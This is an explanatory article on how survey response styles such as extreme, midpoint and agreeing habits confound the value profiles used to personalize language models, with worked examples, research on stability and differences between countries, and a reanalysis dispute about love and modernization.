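# Survey response styles and the value profiles used to personalize AI

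## How survey answers become a value profile that steers an AI

By default, a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, gives much the same answer to everyone who types the same question. That works well for arithmetic, but less well for advice on whether to leave a safe job or move closer to an ageing parent. Personalization means trying to fit the answer to the person asking, and one way to do it starts with a questionnaire about values. A person rates a few dozen short statements, and software turns the ratings into a value profile (some researchers say "preference vector"), a list of numbers showing how much priority the person gives each value. Making the model's output depend on this profile is called conditioning.

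The ratings reflect both people's values and their habits in using rating scales, which survey researchers call response styles. Whatever the question is about, some people favour the endpoints, some favour the middle, and some agree with most of what they read. These habits affect the profile built from the ratings.

### Rating scales and the World Values Survey

A rating scale is a fixed set of ordered answers to which researchers attach numbers. Interviewers for the World Values Survey, an academic programme that compares beliefs and values across societies, use several kinds. They ask how important family or religion is in the respondent's life, with four answers from "very important" to "not at all important". For other questions, they read out statements and record agreement on a four-step or five-step scale. Only the five-step scale has a neutral middle answer for respondents who prefer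 one. Respondents rate their life satisfaction from 1 to 10. One question uses a list instead of a rating scale, asking respondents to pick up to five of eleven qualities that children might learn at home.

None of the rating scales specifies how strongly a person has to feel before ticking "strongly agree". Respondents decide that for themselves, and there is no reason to expect them all to use the same threshold.

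The World Values Survey has run since 1981 in more than 120 countries, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey (WVS)*, and its eighth wave began in January 2024. The seventh wave comprised 64 surveys and more than 80,000 respondents, most of them interviewed face to face, according to the catalogue record in IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024). The survey is meant for comparing populations, and interviewers tell respondents that researchers will use their answers in generalized form only. A system that uses the same sort of answers to serve one person is using them for a purpose the survey was not designed for.

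### Schwartz's questionnaire and his theory of values

Personalization researchers often use a different instrument, the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Respondents read short descriptions of people and rate how similar each person is to them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). One portrait, of somebody who wants to be rich and own expensive things, measures the value of power without using the word. Schwartz (2003), *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, brought a 21-item version into the European Social Survey. In it, Schwartz explains that concrete portraits suit people with little schooling better than ratings of abstract words did, and he estimates that the 21 items take five to six minutes.

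A longer version, with 57 items, measures the 19 narrower values into which Schwartz and colleagues divided the original ten in 2012. *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* (Sommer, Dorer and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer version for the European Social Survey's twelfth round, in 2025–26. It has 20 portraits, nearly all one sentence long and without "he" or "she". In both short versions, every portrait shows someone who cares about the value it measures, so a higher rating always raises the score for that value, and a respondent who finds most of the people described "somewhat like me" scores higher on every value.

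The questionnaire is based on Schwartz's theory, which defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in a person's life. Schwartz distinguishes ten values: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism (concern for all people and for nature), benevolence (concern for those close by), tradition, conformity and security. He arranges them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting values on opposite sides. Power and achievement are neighbours because authority over others and personal success tend to reinforce each other. Achievement is opposite benevolence because people pursuing their own success often get in the way of those who need help, and stimulation is opposite tradition because pursuing novelty undermines old customs. The circle has two main oppositions, self-enhancement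 versus concern for others and openness to change versus conservation. Schwartz reports that this basic structure appeared in samples from 67 nations.

Schwartz's definition also holds that values are ordered by importance *relative to one another*, and that this order guides action. The dispute over corrections depends on this part of the definition. His example is going to church, which may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence, but at the expense of hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. Whether a person goes therefore depends on how important the first group is to them relative to the second, so someone who values tradition highly may still not go if they value pleasure more. *Understanding values* (Schwartz, 2022), a later restatement, adds that people do pursue competing values, but not in a single act.

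Suppose two people both rate tradition 5, but the first rates nearly everything else 5 or 6, while the second gives mostly 2s and 3s. Their scores for tradition are equal if ratings are read as amounts, but if they are read as priorities, tradition ranks above most other values only for the second person. Schwartz reads ratings as priorities, so he treats a person's average rating over all items as a reflection of how they use the scale, which researchers must correct for whenever they compare people or relate values to anything else.

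Subtracting a person's average rating loses nothing of interest if values are only a matter of relative importance. But one person could conceivably care more than another about nearly everything, and then the average would partly reflect that difference. Schwartz distrusts differences in the average, but he assumes the spread of a person's ratings is real, on the grounds that it reflects how sharply that person distinguishes among values. Someone who prefers the ends of the scale would also produce a wide spread.

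### From question to conditioned output

Turning questionnaire answers into a value profile that steers an AI takes five steps. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) built a system that carries out all five, using the 57-item PVQ.

1. *Question.* The respondent reads a portrait and the six possible answers.
2. *Answer.* The respondent picks one. What the person values and how the person uses scales both go into the choice, and only the choice is recorded.
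3. *Score.* Software averages the ratings of the items that belong to the same value. With 57 items and 19 values, that makes three items per value on average.
4. *Profile.* The scores go into one list, usually after some adjustment. Poole and Jahanbakhsh rescale them against the respondent's own average, so that a negative number marks a value the person ranks below his or her usual level.
5. *Conditioned output.* The model answers a request in a way that depends on the list.

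A response style enters the data at the second step. Researchers can try to prevent this by asking a different kind of question, or try to remove the style's effect when they calculate the profile from the answers. After that, the model receives only the resulting numbers.

They start from values because values hold across situations. What someone asked last week may be a poor guide to a new dilemma, but if that person values security over novelty, that priority should apply to both.

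A language model converts incoming text into long lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer transforms the lists using weights, which are numbers set during training, and the model derives the next piece of text from the final result. The intermediate lists are called activations. In the fifth step, a profile can act on the text, the activations or the weights.

Conditioning by prompt means writing the profile into the text that the model receives. A simple template in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) gives a person's score for a value and explains that the scale runs from 1 (unimportant) to 6 (very important). Other prompts replace numbers with phrases, so that a high score becomes "strongly prioritizes". The model itself doesn't change, and deleting the text undoes the effect. But the model doesn't adjust the scores for how a respondent uses the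 scale. If someone's raw scores are 5 for nearly everything, a prompt like this one describes a person who strongly values both wealth and equality.

Activation steering happens while the model generates its answer. Engineers first collect pairs of texts, one that strongly expresses a value and one that does not, and run both through the model. They then average the difference in activations over many pairs to get a direction that represents the value. If *h* is the list of activations at some layer and *d* is that direction, steering replaces *h* with *h* + *cd*, where *c* sets the strength. The profile can determine which directions to add and, in principle, how much of each.

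The remaining method adds a small set of new weights and trains only those. The usual technique is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps a large table of weights fixed and adds the product of two thin tables to it. If the large table is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds nearly 17 million numbers, while two thin tables of width eight hold about 65,000 in total. Poole and Jahanbakhsh trained one such add-on for each value, using pairs of replies, so that the model became more likely to produce the reply expressing the value than the one lacking it. The user's profile then determines which add-ons to switch on.

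*YNTP-100* (2025), a benchmark for imitating individual people, groups prompting and steering together because both leave the model's weights unchanged. Training on each user's own data, by contrast, requires a lot of data where there is often little, uses much more computation than prompting, and risks fitting one person's quirks too closely, as *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Training per value avoids most of these problems because the system needs only the user's questionnaire answers, but those answers are then its only information about the user's values.

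### Why a confound matters more for one person than for a country

A confound is something other than the thing of interest that also affects a measurement, so that the measurement alone cannot show which of the two is responsible. For example, heavy boots are a confound for body weight when people are weighed with their shoes on. In a value profile, a 6 for achievement may come from an ambitious person or from a moderately ambitious one who tends to choose answers at the end of the scale.

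In the simplest case, a score is the sum of three parts:

score = value + habit + slip

The slip is whatever varies by chance, such as a misread word or a passing mood. Now take the average over a country. The European Values Study's *New dataset versions* gives the size of the combined European and World Values Surveys for 2017–2022: more than 156,000 respondents in 92 countries or regions, or about 1,700 in each. Suppose people's habits push their scores up or down by half a point, as a typical amount, with the ups and downs balancing across the population. Chance errors in an average shrink with the square root of the number of people, so the habits would throw the country's average off by roughly 0.5/√1,700, which is about a hundredth of a point. Nobody would notice. (Habits that a whole country shares do not balance out, and they are a problem for survey researchers too.)

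For the one person the AI is advising, the half point remains. Asking more questions of the same type reduces the effect of slips, which differ from item to item, but hardly reduces the effect of a habit that influences every item in much the same way. Asking again later doesn't help either. Schwartz cites two studies of students who filled in the PVQ twice, two weeks apart in Israel and six weeks apart in Germany. The correlations between the two occasions ranged from .62 to .88, depending on the value and the country. These correlations suggest that the measurement is stable, but a stable habit would raise them just as a stable value does.

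Slips matter for individuals too. A coefficient called alpha, which normally lies between 0 and 1, measures how closely answers to the items for one value are related. In the Israeli student sample for which Schwartz reports it, alpha for the PVQ ranged from .37 for tradition to .79 for hedonism. He attributes the low figures to the small number of items and their deliberate breadth. He's probably right that such scores are good enough for finding patterns in a large sample, but a profile of one person relies on that person's answers alone.

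The answers still contain some information about people's values. Among 200 Israelis, the importance of tradition correlated at .48 with religiosity, and among 5,867 Italians, the importance of stimulation correlated at −.29 with age. A questionnaire that measured only how people fill in forms would not produce that pattern. But Schwartz controlled for scale use before computing these correlations, so they support the corrected scores and provide little evidence for the raw ones.

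There is also some evidence that people recognize themselves in the value profile from their survey answers. For *AI and My Values* (2026), 20 people chatted with an AI over several weeks, and a model then filled in the PVQ on each person's behalf, based on the chats. Shown both value charts without being told which was which, 15 of the 20 preferred the one from their own survey answers. For this small group of mostly young people, the survey described their values better than the model did, but the comparison doesn't show how accurate the survey profile was.

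A value profile therefore reflects both a person's values and how they use a six-point scale, and we cannot tell from the scores alone how much each contributes. Which contributes more? And do survey researchers' corrections for response style help an AI match the person it serves, or do they also remove real information about them?

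## Extreme, midpoint and agreeing habits, and what each does to a profile

Extreme responding is a preference for the endpoints of a scale, which turns fairly mild opinions into 1s and 6s. Midpoint responding is a preference for the middle, and acquiescence is a habit of agreeing. An acquiescent respondent may agree both that a good life needs adventure and that it needs routine.

*Response Styles in Survey Research*, a literature review by Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas, lists eight styles. Most of the others are variations on these three. Disacquiescence, for example, is a tendency to disagree with everything, and "mild" responding means avoiding the endpoints. Careless answering is different because the person clicks more or less at random, and Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas don't predict how it affects results. A profile averaged from enough random clicks would fall near the middle of the scale,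 so it could be mistaken for a midpoint responder's.

These habits are partly stable within a person, but they also depend on circumstances. According to the review, telephone interviews produce more acquiescence and more extreme answers than paper or web questionnaires, people agree more when their minds are busy with something else, and people answering in a second language use the endpoints less and the midpoint more. Labeling every answer and adding a neutral middle answer each increase acquiescence and reduce extreme responding. The PVQ labels all six answers but has no neutral one, so these two features of its format have opposite effects.

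### Shift and stretch

One simple model covers all three habits. Let *p* be the priority a person really gives to a value, in scale points above or below the middle. On a six-point scale, where the middle is 3.5,

answer = 3.5 + *a* + *s* × *p* + noise

The shift, *a*, adds the same amount to every answer. It is positive for acquiescent people and negative for disacquiescent ones. The stretch, *s*, multiplies each answer's distance from the middle, and it is above 1 for extreme responders and below 1 for midpoint responders. The noise term represents chance slips. Respondents must choose a whole number from 1 to 6, so the model rounds the result, raises anything below 1 to 1, and lowers anything above 6 to 6.

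Someone with *a* = 0 and *s* = 1 uses the scale "plainly" only in the sense that they use it like the average respondent.

The idea came to well-being research from marketing, where Rossi, Gilula and Allenby, in *Overcoming scale usage heterogeneity*, gave each respondent one number for how much their ratings are shifted up or down and one for how much they are stretched. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, tested whether two numbers per person are enough. They asked 3,358 people in the United States to rate things that are the same for everyone, such as the darkness of a circle, on a slider from 0 to 100. If people differ only in shift and stretch, plotting one group's average ratings against another's should give a straight line, and it very nearly did. In a longer follow-up survey, individual respondents also fitted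 the pattern.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) also reports experiments in which people used scales in an only mildly non-linear way. It then re-estimates more than 40,000 statistical effects from over 80 economics papers on well-being. The direction of the effects hardly ever depended on this non-linearity, but their relative sizes did. For a value profile, this suggests that the order of the scores is more trustworthy than any claim that one value counts twice as much as another.

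### Five respondents

The five invented respondents below rated four values. Each score is an average over several portraits, so it may not be a whole number. The example leaves out noise and rounding for now.

| Respondent | *a* | *s* | Benevolence | Self-direction | Security | Power | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (plain) | 0 | 1 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| E (extreme) | 0 | 2 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
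| M (midpoint) | 0 | 0.5 | 3.9 | 3.65 | 3.35 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| A (acquiescent) | 0.7 | 1 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| W (plain, nearly indifferent) | 0 | 1 | 3.9 | 3.65 | 3.35 | 3.1 | 3.5 |

P, E, M and A have the same priorities: +0.8 for benevolence, +0.3 for self-direction, −0.3 for security and −0.8 for power. All four profiles rank the values correctly, because adding a constant or multiplying by a positive number doesn't change their order.

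A's shift raises the average by 0.7 and leaves the differences between values alone. With E and M it is the other way round. The average stays at 3.5, while the gap between benevolence and power, 1.6 points for P, grows to 3.2 for E and shrinks to 0.8 for M. (The average stays put only because these priorities balance around the middle. If somebody's priorities lie mostly above it, stretching them raises the average too.)

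These habits make comparisons between people misleading. A scores 3.4 on power and E scores 1.9, so a reader would think that A cares much more about power. E also scores higher than P on benevolence but lower on power, so subtracting the same number from all of E's scores could not make E's profile match P's.

E is a somewhat exaggerated example. Benjamin and colleagues estimated that 95 percent of people have a stretch between 0.4 and 1.6 on their 0 to 100 slider, a range that includes M's stretch but not E's.

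W uses the scale as P does but has priorities half as strong: +0.4, +0.15, −0.15 and −0.4. W's scores are therefore identical to M's, although M definitely puts kindness before influence and is shy about saying so, whereas W doesn't much mind either way. An AI weighing a job offer for each of them should treat them differently, but it can't distinguish them using the four scores.

Benjamin and colleagues call this the fundamental identification problem of scale use. It follows from the formula, because the answers depend only on the product *s* × *p*. Halving the stretch and doubling every priority gives the same answers. Taking 0.7 off the shift *a* and adding 0.7 to every *p* also leaves the answers unchanged, so A's scores could equally come from a plain respondent who cares more about everything. More decimals or a finer scale would not distinguish the two.

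Statisticians can still estimate *a* and *s* from the answers alone if they make assumptions about how priorities vary from person to person, as Rossi and colleagues did. The estimates then depend on those assumptions and on having many answers per person. In the manual for software that fits this model, McCulloch and Rossi warn against using it on data with only a few questions.

### Correlations between values

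Response styles also affect how values appear to be related across people. Suppose that response style typically shifts a person's scores up or down by half a point, that people typically differ by 0.6 points in how much they actually prioritize each value, and that two values are unrelated. Because each person's shift affects both scores, the scores correlate at 0.25/(0.36 + 0.25), or about .41. If the two values actually conflict, with a correlation of −.40, their scores correlate at about +.17, which hides the conflict.

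Differences in stretch can produce correlations of either sign. P, E and M score 4.3, 5.1 and 3.9 on benevolence and 2.7, 1.9 and 3.1 on power. Whenever one score goes up, the other goes down by the same amount, so the two correlate at −1 even though P, E and M do not actually differ on either value. Differences in stretch also make their benevolence and self-direction scores correlate at +1.

If styles are unrelated to priorities and the average stretch is 1, the general rule (leaving out noise, rounding and the cut-off) is

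Cov(scores) = Var(*a*) + [1 + Var(*s*)] × Cov(priorities) + Var(*s*) × *m*₁ × *m*₂

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the average priorities for the two values, measured from the middle of the scale. The first term is always positive. The last is positive if people on average rate both values on the same side of the middle and negative if they rate them on opposite sides. Benjamin and colleagues derive a longer version, with extra terms for the case where people with a certain style also tend to have certain priorities. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas give a simpler rule of thumb, that extreme responding weakens correlations and midpoint responding strengthens them. In the shift-and-stretch model this is true only some of the time.

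The reviewers cite a marketing study by Baumgartner and Steenkamp to show how large the effect can be in real data. Health consciousness correlated at .28 with ethnocentrism, which is hard to explain, and at .40 with quality consciousness, a more plausible link. When the researchers controlled for response styles, the correlation with ethnocentrism fell to .02 and the correlation with quality consciousness fell to .20. The correction seems to have worked for ethnocentrism. For quality consciousness, it's difficult to say whether response styles accounted for the whole drop or the correction also removed part of a real relationship.

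Average scores can also be misleading. Earlier research had found that men and women differ in passive leadership. Moors, whose work the review also describes, found that women used the endpoints more often than men, and that the leadership difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for this.

### Rounding, noise and ties

Everybody's values stay in the right order in the table, but real answers are whole numbers, and rounding can create ties. If each respondent rated a single portrait per value, without noise, P and M would both answer 4, 4, 3, 3, and E would answer 5, 4, 3, 2. Only E's answers rank all four values, so a wide stretch can preserve information that a plain respondent's answers lose. Asking about several portraits for each value helps P and M, because the portraits differ a little in appeal and the average ends up nearer to 4.3 than to 4.

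Noise is most likely to put a midpoint responder's priorities in the wrong order. Suppose chance errors typically move every score by half a point, independently of each other. P's benevolence score, which should be half a point above self-direction, would come out higher about 76 percent of the time. The figure is about 92 percent for E but 64 percent for M, which is not much better than tossing a coin. Multiplying M's scores by two to undo the habit would double the errors along with the differences between the scores, so the order would be wrong just as often.

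The cut-off at the top of the scale permanently loses information. For a respondent with the same priorities as P, a stretch of 2 and a shift of 1.5, the formula gives 6.6, 5.6, 4.4 and 3.4. On a scale with a 7, the answers would be 7, 6, 4 and 3. The PVQ stops at 6, so they are 6, 6, 4 and 3, which makes benevolence and self-direction equal.

No later calculation can undo this tie. Any correction formula adjusts two equal scores in the same way, and a respondent who put self-direction first could have given the same pair of 6s. Breaking the tie requires other information, such as the answer to a question about which of the two values matters more. People who reject most portraits outright produce the same kind of tie at the bottom of the scale.

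### How researchers measure the habits

The easiest way to measure these habits is to count answers. The share at the two endpoints is an index of extreme responding, and the share at the midpoint is an index of midpoint responding. For acquiescence, researchers use the share of agreeing answers or the average rating. For example, in *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026), each participant gave 36 ratings on a five-point scale. The researchers used each participant's mean rating as the acquiescence index and the share of 1s and 5s as the index of extreme responding, and compared both between cultural groups.

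Counting answers of a given type is easy with any questionnaire, but the counts reflect opinions as well as habits. Lucci, Stone and colleagues, in *How Can We use Mixture, Multi-Process, and Other Multi-dimensional Item Response Theory*, counted endpoint answers on three personality scales that 11,407 German-speaking people filled in. The share of endpoint answers correlated at .74 with the trait score on the scale for openness to feelings, but at only .15 for anxiety and −.10 for compliance. People with intense feelings will often tick "strongly agree" when all the questions are about feelings, so counting endpoint answers doesn't separate them from extreme responders.

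A better test of acquiescence is to ask for agreement with opposite statements. Suppose a questionnaire describes one person who cares about helping others and another who doesn't. The second description is a reverse-keyed item, because agreeing with it means having less of what the questionnaire measures. In the model, A answers 5.0 to the first and 3.5 + 0.7 − 0.8 = 3.4 to the second. A plain respondent who really cares more than A does would also answer 5.0 to the first, but only 2.0 to the second. The plain respondent's two answers average 3.5, while A's average 4.2, and the difference of 0.7 is A's shift toward agreement.

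Reversing a statement does not correct for the stretch. M and W would both answer 3.9 to one version and 3.1 to the other, because reversal changes the sign of *s* × *p* but leaves *s* and *p* multiplied together.

The statements also have to be true opposites, and Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas note that these are hard to write. Someone who agrees with both may have understood the second one differently. Respondents also seem to search their memory in a different way when a reversed question closely follows the original. Most existing questionnaires are not balanced between the two kinds of statement.

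The reviewers prefer to add questions that are unrelated to each other and to the survey's topic. Strong feelings about diet need not go with strong feelings about football, trains and taxes, so a person who answers all of these with 6s and 1s probably tends to choose extreme answers whatever the question. The added questions could also separate M from W, provided that W is not lukewarm about everything. M would stay near the middle throughout, while W would use the rest of the scale on questions about things W cared about. This method makes the questionnaire longer. The reviewers recommend five extra items for each style indicator in an ordinary survey, and 10 to 14 if the survey is about response styles.

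One comparison in the review, by De Beuckelaer and colleagues, found moderate to strong correlations between the cheap and expensive methods for extreme responding. For acquiescence, both methods gave the same overall level, but their correlation was low to very low, so they disagreed about which people were acquiescent. This might not matter much for a country average, but it is a serious problem for correcting one person's profile.

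Benjamin and colleagues also object that the additional questions work only if the answers are unrelated to the thing being measured once scale use is accounted for. Life satisfaction, which they study, is related to almost everything psychologists ask about, and values are probably just as hard to isolate. Ratings of circles and lines avoid this problem. In the team's data, people who gave such images higher ratings also rated their own well-being slightly higher. The correlation was .12, and the correlation for the spread of the ratings was also .12. These correlations are weak, but they are good evidence of a habit that has nothing to do with content.

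### What the PVQ cannot separate

The PVQ offers none of these checks. It has six possible answers, so there is no midpoint to count, and M would alternate between 3 and 4. Carepatron's *Portrait Values Questionnaire*, a copy of the 40-item version, labels these two answers "a little like me" and "somewhat like me". The next two are "like me" and "very much like me", so four of the six answers express some similarity.

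The neutral point, if there is one, therefore lies between 2 and 3, not at the arithmetic middle of 3.5. An extreme responder may well exaggerate away from that point. Doubling P's distances from 2.5 instead of from 3.5 gives 6.1, 5.1, 3.9 and 2.9, before the cut-off. The average rises from 3.5 to 4.5, so a habit modeled as pure stretch now looks like acquiescence too.

The PVQ also has no reverse-keyed portraits. The closest equivalent is a pair of portraits for conflicting values, but agreeing with both is not a contradiction, since plenty of people want to be rich and also want the world to be fair. The PVQ therefore can't distinguish acquiescence from caring about everything.

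The ambiguity shows in PVQ data. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, analysed five samples of people who had completed versions of the questionnaire, the largest with 54,673 people in 29 European countries. Although Schwartz's circle places some values in conflict, between 76 and 98 percent of the correlations among the ten values were positive. The first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation between people, accounted for 27 to 34 percent of that variation. It correlated at .978 or higher with each person's plain average rating, so the largest single difference between respondents was how high they rated everything.

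Varying shifts would produce this pattern. But Borg and Bardi suggest that a high average may also mark a person who is more "value-guided" in general, and real differences in that trait would produce the same pattern. A personalization system that collects only PVQ answers has no unrelated questions to help tell the two explanations apart, so it has to assume one of them.

### Evidence from response times

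Psychologists timed every click in three online questionnaires, with 161, 154 and 786 respondents, to learn more about how people answer. Agreeing took 21 to 54 percent longer than not agreeing. In the two questionnaires that had a midpoint, choosing it took about 20 percent longer than choosing a side. Endpoint answers were neither faster nor slower than others.

People with a stronger extreme habit took longer to answer on average, and they were slowest when they chose something other than an endpoint. Response styles are often explained as a way to save effort, but these times don't support that explanation for extreme responding. People with strong agreeing or midpoint habits were about as fast as everyone else.

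For all three habits, the stronger a person's habit, the faster they gave answers that fitted it. Habitual agreers agreed quickly, for example, and people who rarely agreed were quicker to disagree. This speed seems to reflect a routine, but people also answer faster when they hold a clear opinion. A quick 6 for benevolence could therefore come from an extreme responder or from someone with no doubts about benevolence.

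## How strong the habits are and how they differ between countries

Correcting someone's answers for a response style makes sense only if the person shows the same style on other days and with other questions. In 1965 the psychologist Rorer reviewed the evidence for this and concluded that response styles were a myth. Researchers had mostly given people the same or related questions twice, and someone who ticks "strongly agree" both times may just hold a strong opinion. To demonstrate a habit, researchers would have to find it across unrelated sets of questions.

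### Stability over time and across topics

Weijters (2006), in *Response Styles in Consumer Research*, ran the kind of test that Rorer's objection called for. Members of a Belgian online panel rated 52 statements, which he had picked at random from a handbook of marketing scales. A year later they rated 112 different statements, and 604 people gave usable answers both times. The statements had very little to do with each other, and yet a lasting personal tendency accounted for 58 percent of the differences between people in extreme responding, 57 percent in midpoint responding, 49 percent in acquiescence and 44 percent in disacquiescence. (These shares leave out the noise from individual statements.)

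Response styles are almost as stable over longer periods. *The Stability of Extreme Response Style and Acquiescence Over 8 Years* (2016), which used random sets of questions from a German panel study, reports that on average 49 to 59 percent of the variation in these styles was stable.

Roughly half of the differences in style on a given day are temporary. A system that used last year's measurement of a user's style to correct this year's answers would miss that half, which is a good reason to measure style and values in the same sitting. Even within one sitting, people are "largely but not completely consistent", according to *The individual consistency of acquiescence and extreme response style in self-report questionnaires*.

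Kieruj and Moors (2013), in *Response style behavior*, found extreme responding whether a scale had 5, 6, 7, 9, 10 or 11 answer options. They asked 6,843 members of a Dutch panel about working mothers, nature and ethnocentrism, and randomly assigned each person one of these scale lengths. People who responded more extremely had also picked more endpoints on 18 unrelated questions in earlier surveys, with correlations from .37 to .49.

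Acquiescence was barely detectable in the same data, even though half the statements were reverse-keyed, which is the right design for finding it. This is possibly because the statements were easy to understand. Messick (1966) recounts in *The Psychology of Acquiescence* that psychologists first described acquiescence as a tendency to agree with items that people are at a loss to answer.

### How much people differ

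In the Belgian sample, people chose an endpoint for about 22 percent of the statements. Weijters's estimates imply that the lasting part of extreme responding has a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. Someone one standard deviation above the average therefore picks an endpoint for about one statement in three, and someone one standard deviation below it does so for about one in ten.

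The shift is smaller. Agreement minus disagreement has a standard deviation of about 0.2 points on the seven-point scale for the lasting part, and perhaps 0.3 on a given day, with the temporary part added. A, with a shift of 0.7, would be rare in Belgium. A typical shift of 0.3 points instead of half a point would lower the spurious correlation between two unrelated values from .41 to .20, which is still enough to hide a mild conflict.

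Response styles also vary with age and schooling. People with six years of schooling would, on average, choose endpoints 10.8 percentage points more often than people with 18 years, and midpoints 9.6 points more often. Between the ages of 20 and 70, the use of endpoints rises by 13 points and the use of midpoints by 5. Weijters combines these effects and concludes that the answers of 70-year-olds with little schooling cluster at 1, 4 and 7 on a seven-point scale. But age, schooling and sex together explained less than a tenth of the lasting differences in any style, so a system couldn't work out a user's style from demographics.

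People who favour 1, 4 and 7 don't fit the shift-and-stretch model, in which extreme and midpoint responding are opposites. In the Belgian data the two habits were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −.03 after Weijters controlled for demographics. Benjamin and colleagues found straight lines using a slider with 101 positions, which may explain part of the discrepancy. The problem is probably smaller on the PVQ, which has no midpoint.

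### Differences between countries

Baumgartner and Steenkamp (2001), in *Response styles in marketing research*, used representative samples from 11 European Union countries and found that response styles systematically changed people's scores. The effect's size depended on how many items were reverse-keyed and how far the average answer was from the midpoint. Van Herk, Poortinga and Verhallen (2004), in *Response Styles In Rating Scales*, compared marketing surveys from six countries and found more acquiescence and more extreme responding around the Mediterranean than in north-western Europe. De Jong, Steenkamp and colleagues (2008), in *Using Item Response Theory to Measure Extreme Response Style in Marketing Research*, measured extreme responding in 12,506 consumers across 26 countries on four continents.

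*What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (Harzing, 2017) summarizes the broadest description of national patterns, Harzing's 2006 mail survey, which also covered 26 countries. Northern and western Europeans agreed less and disagreed more than southern Europeans and most Latin Americans. Asian countries did not share a single style. Respondents in China and Hong Kong often chose the midpoint and seldom the endpoints, while those in India and Malaysia did nearly the reverse. Japan had the least agreement, the most disagreement and the most midpoint answers of all 26 countries.

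Response styles can also differ between groups within a country. Malaysians of Chinese descent generally fell between Malays and respondents in China and Hong Kong, so a personalization system that subtracted the average Malaysian style would be wrong for both groups. In a later study, Harzing and her collaborators found smaller differences between countries when people answered in English than when they answered in their native language. Replacing a five-point scale with a seven-point one reduced extreme and midpoint responding but did very little to reduce national differences in agreeing and disagreeing.

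Much of this research used agree–disagree statements rather than portraits like those in the PVQ. Smith, Vignoles and colleagues compared the two formats in 55 cultural groups from 33 nations. Acquiescence on agree–disagree statements was strongest in cultures that favour harmony, similarity to others and openness to influence, but on portraits of the kind Schwartz uses it was strongest in cultures that favour self-reliance and consistency. Correcting PVQ scores with published country figures for acquiescence could therefore make them less accurate. Extreme responding varied less between formats.

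Diamantopoulos, Reynolds and Simintiras (2006), in *The impact of response styles on the stability of cross‐national comparisons*, also found that national differences in response style changed with the form of the question. The differences look steadier when averaged over many questions. He, Bartram and colleagues, in *Response Styles and Personality Traits*, calculated style scores for countries from six rounds of the International Social Survey Programme. They treated each round as one item and obtained alphas (a measure of consistency) between .84 and .88, so countries with a strong habit in one round tended to have it in the others.

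### Love and modernization in 45 countries

A dispute about love shows how much a conclusion can depend on how people use rating scales. *Modernization, collectivism, and gender equality predict love experiences in 45 countries* (Sorokowski, Kowal and colleagues, 2023) analysed 9,474 people's answers to 45 statements about intimacy, passion and commitment in their relationships. The researchers compared the answers with each country's Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy, and controlled for national collectivism, temperature, sex and relationship length. People in more developed countries generally reported more love, but above an index of about 0.85 the average tended to fall again.

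The differences between countries were small. Only about 3.5 percent of the variation that the main model left unexplained was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country. Even a small difference between countries in how people use the scale would be enough to change the shape of the curve.

Ulitzsch, Henninger and Meiser (2024), in *Differences in response-scale usage are ubiquitous in cross-country comparisons*, suspected extreme responding in a questionnaire about love that uses a nine-point scale. They pointed out that people in two countries could love equally strongly but choose 6 on average in one country and 8 in the other, if they differ in how much of the range of love they think the middle answers cover.

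To test this, they fitted two models from item response theory (IRT), which calculates the probability of each answer from a person's hidden trait and the properties of the question. Both models have thresholds, the levels of love at which answers shift from one option to the next. The simpler model used the same thresholds for every country, so countries' answers could differ only through differences in love. The extended model added one number per country, which moved its thresholds symmetrically outwards or inwards. This is close to giving each country its own stretch. Moving the thresholds outwards widens the range of love that leads to middle answers, and moving them inwards widens the range that leads to the endpoints.

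Then they related the countries' estimated love to development and development squared. A negative coefficient on the squared term means the curve bends downwards. The coefficient was −0.06 with common thresholds (95 percent interval −0.10 to −0.02) and −0.04 with country-specific thresholds (−0.10 to 0.01).

Because that interval includes zero, the data no longer give good evidence of a curve, but they don't rule one out, since the lower limit hasn't moved. Ulitzsch and colleagues conclude only that scale use may plausibly have produced the curve. They recommend trying several corrections because it is rarely obvious which one suits the data best.

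In their reply to Ulitzsch and colleagues, Sorokowski and Kowal (2024) objected that the reanalysis left out collectivism, temperature and the other control variables, and combined three components of love that are distinct in theory. This makes it hard to compare with the original study. But both of Ulitzsch's models had these limitations, and the model with common thresholds still reproduced the bend, so the limitations alone can't explain why the evidence for it weakened in the other model.

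They also compared ratings of love with the same people's ratings of social-media use. If people in some countries simply gave higher ratings, the two should be correlated across countries, but the correlation between country averages was −.002. This is decent evidence against acquiescence but weaker evidence against extreme responding, which raises an average only if it is already above the middle of the scale. If ratings of social-media use averaged near the middle, extreme responding would not show up in the correlation.

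Sorokowski and Kowal also point to Greece, where van Herk and colleagues had found the most extreme answers but love scores were the second lowest. Greek scores could be low for other reasons, so one country can't settle the matter. They add that literary history and anthropological fieldwork, which don't use rating scales, also link love to modernization. But the literary study they cite found that love became more common as economies developed, which supports the rise in their curve but not the fall at the end.

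They tried to run the correction themselves but couldn't finish it, so few researchers are likely to adopt it. The simpler model was 20 percent finished after 12 hours. On a stronger computer, it reached 40 percent in 11 hours and then crashed.

### What invariance tests can detect

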